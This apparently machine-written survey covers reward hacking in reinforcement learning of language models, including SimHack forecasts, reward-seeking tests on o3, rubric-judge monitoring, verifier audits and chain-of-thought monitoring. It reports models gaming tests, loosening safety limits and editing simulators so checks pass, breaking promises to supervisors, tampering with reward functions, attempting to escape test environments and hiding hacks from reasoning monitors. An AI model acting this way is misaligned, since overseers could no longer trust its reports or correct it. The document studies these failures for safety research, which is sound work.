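Laidlaw and colleagues use a less demanding standard. They require a proxy only to correlate with the true reward on the starting policy's behaviour, and they call it hackable if fully optimising it gives a lower true reward than the starting policy had. In a traffic simulation, average speed is a reasonable proxy for short journey times. A policy trained to maximise it blocked motorway slip roads, which kept motorway traffic moving while the cars on the slip roads waited indefinitely.

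They recommend replacing KL with *chi-squared divergence*:

χ² = average of (new probability / old probability − 1), over the new policy's responses

KL averages the logarithm of the same ratio, so it increases much less when a very rare response becomes common. Suppose training raises one response's frequency to 1%.

| Original frequency | KL (nats) | χ² |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in a million | 0.08 | 100 |
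| 1 in a billion | 0.15 | 100,000 |

Using chi-squared divergence also prevents the heavy-tail trick in the 1/x³ example, because chi-squared rises from 10,000 to 100 million as the KL divergence falls from 1.06 to 0.0003.

Laidlaw and colleagues prove a minimum for the change in true reward. With each gain measured in standard deviations of that reward under the starting policy, and r as the correlation between the two rewards,

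true gain ≥ (1/r) × (proxy gain − √((1 − r²) × χ²))

For the answers that grew too long, where r is 0.99, the formula guarantees an improvement up to about 2.8 nats. The guarantee is sound but very conservative, since the true reward keeps rising until 12.5 nats and stays above its starting level until 50.

The theorem is not useful at the KL budgets common in RLHF. At 20 nats, the chi-squared divergence is at least e²⁰ − 1, or about 485 million. Even if the proxy and true rewards had a correlation of 0.99, the proxy would have to rise by about 3,000 standard deviations before the theorem guaranteed any improvement in the true reward. The theorem therefore can't explain why long runs often succeed.

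Chi-squared did slightly better than KL as a penalty in the team's language model experiment. The median true reward over five runs was 16.94 with chi-squared and 16.81 with KL, compared with 16.37 for the starting policy. The difference between the two penalties is well within the noise, since the KL runs varied by 0.27, but the chi-squared runs were more consistent, varying by only 0.07.

The team achieved a larger improvement by changing where it measured divergence. In a simulation of insulin treatment, small changes to each dose gradually led to dangerous glucose levels. Penalising changes in the situations the policy reached improved on the starting policy, but penalising changes in the doses did not. The two penalties are equivalent for a chatbot that writes a single response, but they may differ for agents that take many steps.

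*Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* penalises large gradients instead of distance from the starting policy. This steers training towards policies where small changes have little effect on the objective. The paper reports that reward models were more accurate for these policies, and that the gradient penalty outperformed a KL penalty in several language model tasks.

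### When an agent can bring about many outcomes

The theories so far mostly concern modest losses. In *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) consider what happens when a very capable agent fully optimises a fixed proxy that rewards only outcomes. In one example, a coding agent maintains a power grid's software and is rewarded for reducing outages and passing simulated safety tests. Many outages are protective shutdowns, so the agent loosens the safety limits that trigger them, then alters the simulator so the tests still pass. The designer could forbid both tricks but could not list every other trick in advance.

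They define a catastrophe as true reward below a chosen safety threshold. The threshold lies between the reward of an untrained policy, which is useless but mostly harmless, and the reward from perfectly optimising an arbitrary goal, which they expect to be far worse. To keep the agent above the threshold, the proxy must contain at least

D / p

bits of information about the true reward. D measures how hard it is to identify a safe outcome. The number p is the highest chance that a capable agent could bring about any one particular outcome, averaged over possible environments. When p is small, most safe outcomes that the designer might specify will turn out to be impossible, so the proxy has to cover a long list of alternatives.

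For example, if the threshold is 0.5 and optimising an arbitrary goal gives a value of about 0.001, including the theorem's allowance for random variation, then D is about 4 bits. If p is one in a billion, the proxy needs at least 4 billion bits. A comparison between two responses supplies at most one bit, so the designer would need at least 4 billion of them. The largest dataset used by Aouad and colleagues had 300,000 comparisons.

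This conclusion depends a lot on how well the proxy generalises. The basic theorem assumes that learning the value of one outcome reveals nothing about any other, which is plainly false for a reward model built on a pretrained language model. Marklund and colleagues also consider groups of outcomes with identical values. They argue that such groups help little if their outcomes tend to be possible or impossible together. But if a capable agent could nearly always reach some outcome in a broad group, such as "the software works and nothing else has changed", p would be close to 1 and the requirement would fall to a few bits.

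Current RL runs also stop well short of perfect optimisation. Marklund and colleagues prove that, under a mild condition and for any positive number of bits, optimising some proxy to a limited extent yields a better policy than the best untrained one. Together with the catastrophe result, this implies that quality rises and later collapses. The proof does not establish how much optimisation is safe, so a developer can't use it to set a KL budget.

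## Predicting when reward hacking will take over a run

None of these theories predicts when true quality will start to fall. The timing matters even when a program checks every response. A pass-or-fail reward rules out the enormous scores of the heavy-tailed case, but a hack that passes the check still gets the same reward as a correct answer.

A hack can be very rare at first and still turn up early. If one response in 1,000 is a hack, a run with 256 responses per step has a 92% chance of producing at least one within ten steps. Training reinforces hacks most strongly on problems the policy can't yet solve, because a response's advantage depends on how the other attempts at the same problem score. If a hack passes and the other 15 attempts fail, its advantage is +3.87 after dividing by the standard deviation. If eight of the other attempts were correct, its advantage would be only +0.88.

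A trick that works on one problem may work on many others, whereas a correct solution usually fits only its own problem. Suppose each training step raises the log-odds of hacking, ln(p / (1 − p)), by 0.05, starting from a probability p of 1%. The table adds a made-up score and assumes that every hack passes the tests.

| Step | 0 | 46 | 92 | 138 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score | 0.50 | 0.68 | 0.83 | 0.95 |
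| Share of hacks | 0.01 | 0.09 | 0.50 | 0.91 |
| Share of correct answers | 0.49 | 0.59 | 0.33 | 0.04 |

The score rises smoothly and gradually slows down, so a saturating curve would fit it well even though the policy has almost stopped solving problems. If hacks had started at 0.01% of responses instead of 1%, they would have reached half of all responses at step 184 instead of step 92. A starting rate 100 times lower therefore only doubles the wait, and a recipe that reinforces hacks twice as fast would cancel that delay.

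Real runs are less regular. Training can't reinforce a hack in a step where no response contains one, so a very rare hack may spread slowly at first. Geodesic, which studies how a model's tendencies before RL affect what it learns, uses a toy model to illustrate such "rich-get-richer" dynamics. These dynamics can also protect a run, because correct answers get most of the reinforcement on problems where they are already common.

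In *The Effects of Reward Misspecification* (2022), an early report of abrupt shifts, Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt trained agents with flawed proxy rewards on traffic control, pandemic policy, blood glucose control and an Atari game. They varied the agents' capability by changing the size of the network, the length of training and the precision of the agents' actions and observations. More capable agents often earned a higher proxy reward and a lower true reward. In some cases the true reward dropped sharply once capability passed a threshold. In traffic control, for instance, only the larger networks learned to block slip roads. Extrapolating from the weaker agents would not have predicted the drop.

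Language models can find such loopholes too. *Alignment Risks from Capability-Seeking RL Training* describes four artificial environments with different kinds of flaw, which models often learned to exploit without being told to. This shows that hacking can emerge, but a developer planning a run also needs to know how many training steps it will take to appear.

### Simulating a run before training

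In *SimHack*, Deng, Bie and Ponomareva (2026) try to forecast *hacking onset*, which they define as the first training step at which at least half of the sampled responses are hacks. If a run never reaches that point, they record its last step.

The data come from 325 RL runs with 33 recipes, using Qwen3 models with 0.6 billion and 4 billion parameters. The runs produced more than 19.3 million responses and took about 9,000 GPU-hours. The prompts were medium or hard programming problems, and the researchers deliberately left a loophole in the grading. In 305 runs the policy could pass by weakening the checks on its own code, and in the other 20 by satisfying only the examples shown in the prompt. Code earned 0.5 points for compiling and 3 more for passing either a thorough set of tests or the flawed check. The researchers also used the thorough tests to label each response as correct, a hack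 or neither.

SimHack doesn't train a language model. For each prompt, it keeps track of only three probabilities: that the policy will answer correctly, hack, or do something else. A simulated run works like this:

1. Estimate the three probabilities for every prompt from the starting policy's responses.
2. Pick the prompts that the recipe would use in the next step.
3. Draw the planned number of responses to each prompt at random, according to its current probabilities.
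4. Give each response its reward and calculate its advantage, as the real algorithm would.
5. Use these advantages to update the probabilities for all prompts, including those not in the batch.
6. Repeat steps 2 to 5 until the end of the run.

The whole simulation runs 100 times for each recipe, which gives a range of onset times instead of a single date.

The update changes an *offset* added to the log-odds of a correct answer or a hack, each measured against "something else". Leaving out a smoothing term, it is

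new offset = (1 + η × a) × old offset + η × b

Here η follows the learning rate. The term a strengthens or weakens the changes training has already made, and b adds a new push. Both depend on the responses in the batch. Suppose a prompt starts with 10% correct answers, 1% hacks and 89% other responses. With offsets of 1 for correct answers and 4 for hacks, the shares become 16%, 32% and 52%. If the offset for hacks then rises to 5, hacks increase to 56% and correct answers fall to 10%, even though their offset hasn't changed.

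The simulator also has to learn how a hack on one prompt affects behaviour on another. The larger set has 992 prompts and two behaviours for each, so a complete table of these effects would have almost 4 million entries. SimHack instead gives each combination of prompt and behaviour a few short lists of numbers that describe how strongly it influences the other combinations and how strongly they influence it. The researchers fit these numbers to the behaviour recorded at each step of a few real runs, called reference runs.

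### How accurate the forecasts were

In the main test, Deng and colleagues fitted SimHack to ten runs of the 0.6-billion-parameter model, all with the same recipe. They then forecast the median onset for eight recipes with the 4-billion-parameter model and compared the forecasts with real runs that were not used to fit SimHack. As a baseline, they used five real runs of each recipe to predict the median onset of five others. The table gives the average error as a percentage of the real median.

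| Recipe for the larger model | SimHack | Five real runs |
|---|---|---|
| Lower learning rate | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Random order, first version | 13.3 | 16.9 |
| Random order, second version | 13.8 | 27.9 |
| Prompts that attract hacks first | 7.9 | 27.4 |
| Prompts that attract hacks last | 18.1 | 44.5 |
| Easiest prompts first | 9.5 | 8.8 |
| 32 responses per prompt | 19.3 | 40.3 |
| 64 responses per prompt | 8.5 | 22.3 |
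| Average | 11.3 | 23.5 |

If hacking never reached half of the responses at the lower learning rate, the method would assign the final step as the onset for every real and simulated run. The zeros for that learning rate would then follow automatically, so they probably don't show that the forecasts were perfect. Without the lower learning rate recipe, the averages are 12.9% and 26.9%.

A simulator fitted to a smaller model can beat real runs of the actual recipe mainly because onset varies a lot between repeated runs, so five runs give a noisy estimate. The test also exaggerates this noise because it splits the same ten runs into two halves, so when one half happens to contain the early runs, the other contains the late ones. If the test had compared means instead of medians, a forecaster who knew the mean of all ten runs would have had exactly half the baseline's error, or about 11.8%.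 SimHack's error of 11.3% is therefore about as low as this test could be expected to give, but that doesn't mean simulation is more trustworthy than a large number of real runs.

SimHack also ranked the recipes better than the five-run estimates did. Its forecasts had a rank correlation of 0.85 with the real median onsets, compared with 0.67 for the five-run estimates. Both figures are uncertain because there were only eight recipes.

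A cautious developer cares more about the runs in which hacking takes over early than about the median. Deng and colleagues therefore also forecast the step by which hacking would have taken over in a fifth of the runs, penalising late forecasts four times as heavily as equally early ones. On this measure, SimHack's average loss was 7.9%, close to the 8.3% for five real runs. SimHack did better on four recipes and worse on three.

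The ten reference runs took about 133 GPU-hours, less than three runs of the larger model at about 49 each. Measuring the starting policy took substantial extra compute, because the researchers sampled 1,024 responses to each of the 992 prompts, or about a million in total. An average run of the larger model produces only about 49,000 responses, with the standard 256 per step over about 190 steps. Still, a developer can reuse the measurements for every recipe that begins with the same policy, so the method saves compute when there are many recipes to compare.

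### What brings hacking forward

Deng and colleagues found that how often a policy hacks before training does not determine when hacking takes over, so counting those early hacks can't replace the simulator. Some policies that hacked more at the start took much longer to reach the halfway point than policies that hacked less. All eight recipes in the table started from the same policy, so its initial hacking rate can't explain why some led to hacking sooner than others.

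Sampling more responses per prompt could make reward hacking start earlier, presumably because a rare hack is then more likely to appear and be reinforced. The earlier evidence suggests that larger groups of responses help a run get past a plateau, but a developer who raises the group size for that reason can also expect the model to find an existing loophole sooner.

Training on easy prompts first also led to earlier hacking than many other orders. The researchers suggest that this order leaves the hard prompts for the end, when the policy produces few correct answers to compete with the hacks. The advantages calculated above fit this explanation, since a lone hack on a hard problem gets more than four times the advantage of a hack among eight correct answers.

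Deng and colleagues then designed several new prompt orders by hand, used SimHack to pick the four that looked best in simulation, and tested those in real training runs. Onset came 96.6% later on average than with four ordinary orders (random, easiest first, and prompts that attract hacks first or last). The share of correct, unhacked answers before onset was also 4.7% higher in relative terms. Across all eight orders, simulated and real onsets had a rank correlation of 0.79. This is the most useful result in the study because the real runs confirmed a choice made before training. However, the loophole remained, so the new orders only delayed hacking.

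The simulator can also identify individual prompts from which hacking spreads. In the runs where a response could pass by satisfying only the visible examples, most responses that did so were ordinary wrong solutions. Clear-cut hacks were much rarer but eventually took over, so counting the most common failures before training would have drawn attention to the wrong behaviour.

### Where such a forecast stops working

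SimHack's numbers are specific to individual prompts, so it can only simulate recipes that use prompts from the same pool. A developer who adds new problems, as most do when they extend a run, would need new reference runs. The reference runs must also contain the hack. If the policy discovers a different one at step 5,000, SimHack has no category for it. Even a known hack may be too rare to measure beforehand, in which case SimHack uses an assumed small starting probability.

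The labels would be hard to get in practice. Here the researchers had thorough tests that distinguished hacks from correct answers, but a developer with such tests could usually use them as the reward. Developers do sometimes detect hacks without being able to prevent them, since penalising a policy for detected hacks may teach it to hide them, but someone still has to recognise the hack first.

The models were small and wrote short answers without extended reasoning, and the forecasts covered a less than sevenfold increase in model size. Whether they would hold for a frontier model on tasks that take hours is unknown. In the invented run above, the share of correct answers had already fallen from 0.59 to 0.33 by onset, when half the responses were hacks, so a developer should plan to stop well before the predicted step.

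### Which pressures make a trait more common

SimHack can forecast a rise in hacking without explaining what caused it. A behaviour may spread because it earns reward, or because it tends to occur alongside something else that does. Suppose half of a policy's responses are long and half are short, with average rewards of 0.6 and 0.3. Flattery has no effect on the reward, but it appears in 32% of the long responses and 8% of the short ones, or 20% overall. If training makes each response more common in proportion to its reward, long responses will make up two thirds of the total and flattery will rise to 24%. The rise comes from the extra reward for length, so a developer who looked for a reward for flattery would not find one.

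*Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (3 December 2026), from the AI safety research organisation Apollo Research, introduces a framework for measuring such pressures, called Trait Selection Decomposition. Researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research also took part. The framework quantifies how training pressures make a trait more or less common during RL, and the team tested it on several training pipelines. Arguments about why RL produces a given trait have so far been mostly qualitative, and measuring the pressures would let researchers check these arguments against each other. Measurements could also help forecasters, because a cause may carry over to a new training recipe when a fitted curve doesn't.

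*Reward-seeking*, a trait of particular interest, means acting on beliefs about what the grader rewards. It differs from reward hacking because a model can learn one hack as a narrow habit without representing the grader. A reward-seeking model also behaves well as long as it believes that good behaviour earns the reward. But it could switch to a new hack as soon as it learned that the hack would be rewarded, and a forecast based on known hacks would miss the change.

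*Physics of RL* uses a mathematical toy model to study the conditions under which reward-seeking should come to dominate. Thinking about the grader is useful in almost any environment, whereas a narrow habit helps only in some, so more varied training should favour reward-seeking. In the model, reward-seeking can come to dominate however rare it is at first, provided the training is diverse enough. When initial rarity and training diversity are plotted on logarithmic scales, the boundary between runs where it dominates and runs where it doesn't is close to a straight line. This remains a hypothesis about real training, and the model does not predict when reward-seeking would take over.

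### Evidence from a frontier training run

In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) at Apollo and OpenAI looked for reward-seeking in OpenAI's o3. They used checkpoints from an RL run that aimed only at capabilities and included no safety training.

Good behaviour alone can't show whether a model is following its developers or its grader, because the two usually want the same thing. The researchers therefore made them disagree. They trained one copy of a checkpoint on thousands of invented documents in which the grader prefers one style of code and users prefer the opposite. A second copy received documents with the preferences swapped. The measure is the difference between the two copies:

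gap = rate of the style when the grader prefers it − rate of the style when the grader opposes it

A positive gap means that the model follows the grader's preferences over the users'. Documents about the grader alone would not have been enough, because a model might treat the grader's preferences as a guide to the users' and adopt the style for that reason.

Across 14 coding evaluations, the average gap in favour of the grader tended to grow from early to late checkpoints, though its strength varied. When the documents set two other authorities against each other, such as users and OpenAI's leadership, the gap between them changed comparatively little, so RL had mainly made the model more sensitive to the grader rather than to authority in general.

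A second test involved honesty. The model promised a supervisor not to use a restricted tool, then found that it needed the tool to finish the task.

| Checkpoint | Broke the promise when the grader rewards finishing | Broke the promise when the grader rewards honesty | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The late checkpoint was more honest than the earlier one when it believed the grader rewarded honesty. An ordinary honesty test could therefore have shown improvement during training even as the model's honesty came to depend on what the grader rewarded.

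The researchers checked the method on models with known tendencies. The open OpenAI model gpt-oss-120b had an average gap of 33 points before it was trained to reward hack and 86 points afterwards. A companion post, *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (2026), reports that the gap changed much less for a weaker reward hacker based on Kimi K2.5.

The o3 result is good evidence that RL can increase reward-seeking, but it comes from one run of a 2025 model. *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, 2026) repeated the experiment on Olmo 3, an open model with published checkpoints from before and after RL, and did not find the effect. Both results can be right if the effect depends on the amount or kind of RL, but nobody has shown how much RL is needed to produce it.

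Newer models also misbehave less in tests. Apollo Research's *A Science of Scheming* reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra falsified data labels in 0.17% of runs, compared with 36% for GPT-5.6 Sol two months earlier. Google's Gemini 4 Argon misbehaved significantly less than its predecessors. These results count against any simple forecast that more RL must bring more cheating.

The low rates are weaker evidence about what the models would do when nobody is checking. In 41–51% of samples, Astra mentioned that it might be in a test. Apollo, which had three days to test it, concluded that its low rates were not substantial evidence about its alignment either way. Argon's growing awareness of tests also reduced Apollo's confidence. A model that had stopped cheating and one that behaved well only for graders would both score well here. Repeating the o3 experiment on the new models would help distinguish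 between them.

### Three days of lost training

Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) reports that in February 2026 the company discarded three days of RL on its model Mythos Preview after seeing signs of reward hacking. The model had begun to address notes to "the reviewer" in its code comments and replies. Some training prompts mentioned a reviewer, but the model also wrote these notes on tasks that didn't. It had also learned to earn a reward meant for honesty by adding excessive caveats. Anthropic went back to a checkpoint from before the model learned these habits, changed the environments and resumed training.

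The notes to the reviewer resemble the spread that SimHack simulates, in which a habit learned on some prompts appears on others. However, nobody had forecast the notes, and a simulator with fixed categories could have done so only if someone had thought of the habit first. Anthropic noticed the habit early enough to lose only three days, whereas it did not detect the older Claude Sonnet 3.7's tendency to hack until late in training.

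By spring, Anthropic was adding environments faster than it could check them. In April it stopped all changes to its production RL environments for about a month and flagged more than 10% of the environments for faults, including broken tasks and configuration errors as well as loopholes. Even so, some flawed environments stayed in use longer than they should have, because human reviewers had dismissed correct warnings as false alarms.

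To see what such flaws could do, Anthropic later trained a model on 80 real environments it knew were hackable. In simulations, the model tried to break out of its test environment and tampered with its own reward function. Neither the same model before this training nor several released models misbehaved to the same degree. The flaws were far more concentrated than in a normal run, so the experiment shows what hacking can lead to but not how likely that is at the usual rate. In a later account of security incidents involving its models, Anthropic wrote that its pre-release checks had given no warning of misalignment that severe, and that reducing reward hacking becomes harder as models advance.

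## Checking the reward during the run and deciding when to stop

Anthropic lost only three days of training because it caught the new habits early. A developer can look for such problems more systematically with a second, stronger evaluator that is not used in training. Every 20 to 50 steps, the developer saves a checkpoint, has it answer a fixed set of prompts, and grades the answers with both the training scorer and the stronger evaluator. If both apply the same criteria, any difference between their scores comes from the graders.

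The second evaluator has to stay out of the training reward, or the policy will learn to exploit its mistakes too. It is also usually too expensive to use at every step. In *Rubric Dropout*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) trained an 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model on medical and science questions with GPT-4o-mini as the training judge. Every 20 steps, they graded a separate set of answers with both GPT-4o-mini and Claude Sonnet 4.6, which costs about 20 times as much. With a batch of 768 responses, 20 training steps need 15,360 gradings. Checking 300 answers with a judge 20 times as expensive costs as much as 6,000 training gradings, which raises the total grading cost by 39%.

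On medical questions, the two scores rose together until about step 240, when the stronger judge's score peaked at 31.2%. It then fell, while the training judge's score kept rising to 72%. The gap grew from 29 percentage points to as much as 44. On science questions, the stronger judge's score fell from 67.5% to about 46%.

Whether the stronger judge's score is rising or falling matters more than the size of the gap between it and the training scorer's score. A judge that scores everything ten points too low creates a gap, but that constant bias can't make its score fall while the training score rises. A growing gap doesn't prove hacking either, because random errors in the training scorer can widen it while true quality is still rising. A fall in the stronger judge's score is a much clearer warning, although it can still mislead if that judge makes different mistakes as the policy's style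 changes.

Yang and colleagues also tried to slow the decline by ignoring a random 30% or 50% of each rubric's criteria at every step, so that no single trick always earned reward. On science questions, the stronger judge's score late in training averaged 57.4% with half the criteria ignored and 50.4% in the ordinary run. Stopping the ordinary run near step 200 would have helped more, because its score was 67.5% then.

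### Measuring how much new reward is unearned

In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) used two sets of graders to identify rewards that a policy had not earned. They trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model on medical and science questions, each with its own rubric. A verifier marked each criterion as met or not met, and the reward was the weighted share of criteria met. For each subject, they trained once with a weak verifier, GPT-4o-mini, and once with a stronger one, GPT-OSS-120B. Every 25 steps, a panel of three frontier models (GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6) used the same rubrics to grade answers to 300 test prompts.

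Their *exploitation rate* covers only the criteria that the training verifier credits now but did not credit at the previous checkpoint:

exploitation rate = weight of newly credited criteria that all three panel judges reject / weight of all newly credited criteria

If the verifier newly credits 100 criteria of equal weight and the whole panel rejects 40 of them, the rate is 40%.

| Training verifier | Subject | Agreement with the panel before training | Exploitation rate during training |
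|---|---|---|---|
| Weak | Medicine | 82.9% | Rose from 39% to 65% |
| Weak | Science | 75.8% | Rose from 63% to 75% |
| Strong | Medicine | 92.1% | 15–21%, no upward trend |
| Strong | Science | 92.1% | 19–28%, no upward trend |

By the end of the weak-verifier medical run, about two thirds of the newly credited weight was unearned. When Mahmoud and colleagues repeated the run with larger policies, of 14 billion and 32 billion parameters, the unearned share again began near 39% and rose by about 25 points.

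The exploitation rate doesn't show whether the policy is getting better or worse overall, because it ignores criteria that the policy stops meeting. If 65 of 100 new credits are false, the other 35 may be real improvements, but the policy still gets worse if it stops meeting 50 criteria that it used to meet. Chance also affects the rate. The policy writes new answers at every checkpoint, so a verifier that occasionally credits a criterion by mistake will produce new false credits even after the policy has stopped changing. The developer also needs the panel's overall score, which, with the weak verifier, rose much less than the training reward and then levelled off.

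HealthBench, a separate test made up of medical conversations with rubrics written by doctors, gave similar results. Under the weak verifier, the policy's HealthBench score peaked at 0.293 at step 200 and dropped to 0.277 by step 450, losing a quarter of its gain, while the training reward kept rising. Under the strong verifier, it reached 0.319 at step 350 and stayed about there. The drop of 0.016 is small, but chance is a less likely explanation because the panel's score peaked within 100 steps of the HealthBench score in both runs.

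The panel also makes mistakes. Its members scored between 79.4 and 81.3 on macro-F1, a measure of accuracy that gives equal weight to passes and fails, when compared with human experts' marks on about 3,200 criteria per subject. The strong training verifier matched the experts about as well, scoring 80.2 in medicine and 80.1 in science, so some of the false credits under it may be the panel's errors. The weak verifier scored lower, at 76.3 in medicine and 74.5 in science, which supports the comparison between the two verifiers.

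Mahmoud and colleagues sorted 53,447 false credits by cause. In 36% of cases, the criterion had several parts and the answer met only some of them. In 35%, the verifier counted a point that the answer didn't state, and in 29% it accepted a related point in place of the specific one. These shares hardly changed during training and were similar for both verifiers, although the weak one gave about seven times as many false credits. A developer can therefore check how the verifier grades the starting policy's answers for the same errors before training, and split any criterion that has more than one part.

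### A signal from the policy's own probabilities

Three frontier judges are expensive, so Mahmoud and colleagues also developed a signal that needs no outside judge, the *self-internalisation gap*. It compares how the policy writes with and without the rubric in front of it. At each checkpoint, the developer does the following:

1. Put the rubric in the policy's instructions and have it write ten answers to each of 300 prompts.
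2. Calculate the average log-probability per token that the policy gives each answer with the rubric present.
3. Remove the rubric and calculate the same average for the same answers.
4. Subtract the result of step 2 from the result of step 3, and average the differences over all the answers.

Suppose a typical token has a probability of 0.50 with the rubric and 0.40 without it. The gap is ln 0.40 − ln 0.50 = −0.22. If training raises the probability without the rubric to 0.46, the gap shrinks to −0.08. If that probability then falls to 0.44, the gap widens to −0.13. A gap near zero means the policy writes without the rubric much as it would with it.

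The rubric-guided answers are a useful target because they are good from the start. In medicine, the panel scored them at 0.75 before any training and between 0.75 and 0.83 during the weak-verifier run, always at least 0.45 above the policy's ordinary answers. A policy moves towards this target if it learns to meet the rubric, but probably not if it learns to exploit the verifier's errors.

In all four runs, the correlation between the gap and the panel's score was between 0.91 and 0.97. Any two curves that rise and then flatten tend to be highly correlated, so the timing of the peak is a better test. In every run, the gap came closest to zero within 100 steps of the panel's peak. The training reward was always highest at or next to the last checkpoint, so it gave no sign of when to stop the weak-verifier runs. The table shows the weak-verifier medical runs for three sizes of policy.

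| Parameters | Panel's score peaked | Gap closest to zero | Last checkpoint |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 billion | Step 250 | Step 250 | Step 475 |
| 14 billion | Step 200 | Step 200 | Step 450 |
| 32 billion | Step 400 | Step 325 | Step 400 |

Choosing the checkpoint by this gap lost at most 0.13% of the panel's score, compared with 0.45% to 1.81% when choosing by the training reward. Both losses are small, so the main benefit of stopping in these runs would have been to save compute. For the 7-billion-parameter policy, nearly half of the run came after the peak.

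The team trained each configuration only once, so the timing may be less reliable than it appears from these figures. The signal also can't be used to detect a fault in the rubric, because a policy that learned to follow a bad rubric perfectly would bring the gap to zero.

### When the rubric leaves out what matters

The strong-verifier runs had this problem. For the medical run, Mahmoud and colleagues asked the panel to compare the trained model's answers with the starting model's. The judges preferred the trained model on 85.8% of prompts when they had the rubrics, but preferred the starting model on 78.4% when they didn't.

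The judges without rubrics also rated several qualities from 1 to 7. Training raised completeness by 1.07 points but lowered factual correctness by 0.85, relevance by 1.10 and conciseness by 2.91. A stronger verifier reduced the damage but did not eliminate it. In medicine, overall quality fell by 2.26 points with the weak verifier and 0.95 with the strong one. In science, it fell by 1.65 and 0.31 points respectively.

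The likely cause is that the rubrics mostly reward answers for including particular content. Such criteria carried 90.2% of the weight, while criteria that penalised errors or unwanted content carried 8.6%. For example, a rubric might have ten equally weighted criteria, nine for mentioning particular facts and one for making no false claims. A short, accurate answer that mentions four of the facts would score 0.5, while a long answer that mentions seven but includes several false claims would score 0.7.

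After training, the share of these "mention" criteria that the model's answers met rose from 27.6% to 42.5%, while the share of other criteria met fell slightly, from 51.6% to 49.6%. The answers also became longer and contained more incorrect claims. Mahmoud and colleagues point out that these changes occurred together, which does not prove that the weighting caused the decline. Training with reweighted rubrics would test whether it did.

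The judges' preference for the starting model also depends partly on their instructions, which told them to count false claims and to rate a long list with several errors below a shorter, accurate answer. Doctors or patients might care more about completeness. Still, the result shows that a stronger judge with the same rubric is not enough, and that a developer should also have some answers judged without the rubric.

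### How the check itself can decay

A verifier that checks only one requirement of a task needs its own audit. *Better Policies, Worse Verifier Audits* (Cieślak and Łubiński, 2026) shows that testing whether the verifier's scores predict overall success, which a developer might do to save on labelling, can become useless as the policy improves.

Suppose a maths answer succeeds only if it is both correct and in the required format, and a verifier scores the format alone. The test measures AUC, the chance that a randomly chosen success gets a higher score than a randomly chosen failure, with ties counting as half. A value of 1 is perfect and 0.5 is no better than chance. Some failures have the wrong format, and others have the right format but a wrong answer. If q is the share with the right format, then

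AUC = (1 − q) × A_own + q × A_cross

A_own is the format verifier's AUC against wrong-format failures, which it is meant to detect. A_cross is its AUC against right-format failures. A perfect format verifier has an A_own of 1. It gives successes and right-format failures the same score, so its A_cross is 0.5. Its overall AUC is therefore 1 − q + q/2, or 1 − q/2.

| Out of 100 failures | Before training | After training |
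|---|---|---|
| Wrong format | 84 | 4 |
| Right format, wrong answer | 16 | 96 |
| AUC of a perfect format verifier | 0.92 | 0.52 |

The policy has learned the format, so few failures remain for the verifier to catch. These values of q come from a real experiment with GSM8K, a set of school maths problems. In that experiment, the format verifier's AUC dropped from 0.919 to 0.506, although its A_own barely changed, from 0.997 to 0.995.

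A developer who saw 0.506 might replace a verifier that still worked. Worse, the same test could then favour an inferior replacement. In an artificial engine-design task, a perfect verifier of one requirement had an A_own of 1 and an A_cross of 0.5, while a learned one had 0.966 and 0.519. The learned verifier was worse at its own job but knew a little about the other requirement. The test prefers it whenever q exceeds

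q* = loss in A_own / (loss in A_own + gain in A_cross) = 0.034 / (0.034 + 0.019) = 0.64

In that experiment q was 0.97, and the perfect verifier scored 0.515 against the learned one's 0.532.

Retraining, or *refreshing*, the verifier on the policy's current outputs in response to a low score can do harm in two ways. If the labels record overall success, the format verifier learns to penalise correctly formatted answers that have the wrong result, so its score no longer measures format alone. If the labels correctly record the format, the verifier still has hardly any format errors to learn from, because the current outputs contain so few.

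Cieślak and Łubiński tested both cases on a task in which language models design software for processing heart signals within limits on delay, computation and memory. A verifier checked the designs against those limits. Cieślak and Łubiński refreshed the verifier on outputs from trained policies, then measured how well it recognised violations in outputs from before training. The figures are AUCs for two policies, Llama and Phi, and two kinds of verifier, a small neural network and a set of decision trees.

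| Refresh data | Llama, network | Llama, trees | Phi, network | Phi, trees |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| Current outputs, labelled by overall success | 0.883 | 0.567 | 0.908 | 0.519 |
| Current outputs, labelled by the limits | 0.999 | 0.765 | 0.994 | 1.000 |
| The same, plus an equal number of old outputs | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |

A rule that refreshed the verifier with overall-success labels whenever the audit score fell by 0.05 would have done so in all four cases, even though the original verifier was perfect and needed no refresh. Refreshing damaged the verifier, and when it was used to help choose among 16 designs, more of the chosen designs broke the limits. The audit score rose after two of the refreshes and fell after the other two.

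The remedy is to save examples of each kind of failure from earlier in training, test the verifier on them directly, and include them in any refresh. This fits the earlier finding by Wolf and colleagues that reward models worked best when trained on preference data from every round. Saving the failures early also takes much less labelling. To collect 50 wrong-format failures, a developer would have to label about 60 failed answers when q is 0.16, but 1,250 when q is 0.96.

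The verifiers in the refresh experiment were tiny, and nobody has measured the same damage in a verifier the size of a language model. The AUC formula also applies only to a test against overall success. Mahmoud and colleagues avoid that problem by comparing verdicts on each criterion, but a simple agreement rate can mislead in a similar way. If 99% of answers meet a criterion, a verifier that approves everything agrees with the panel 99% of the time.

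### Deciding when to stop

If a policy reasons in writing, the developer can also have another model read the reasoning. OpenAI's *CoT Monitoring* reports that this can detect reward hacking far better than checking only actions and outputs. The reasoning should not be part of the reward. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), as quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), describes a small run in which training pressure on the reasoning cut hacking-related terms by 61% while signs of hacking rose by 26%. The share of hacks that the model did not disclose grew from 11.2% to 36.4%.

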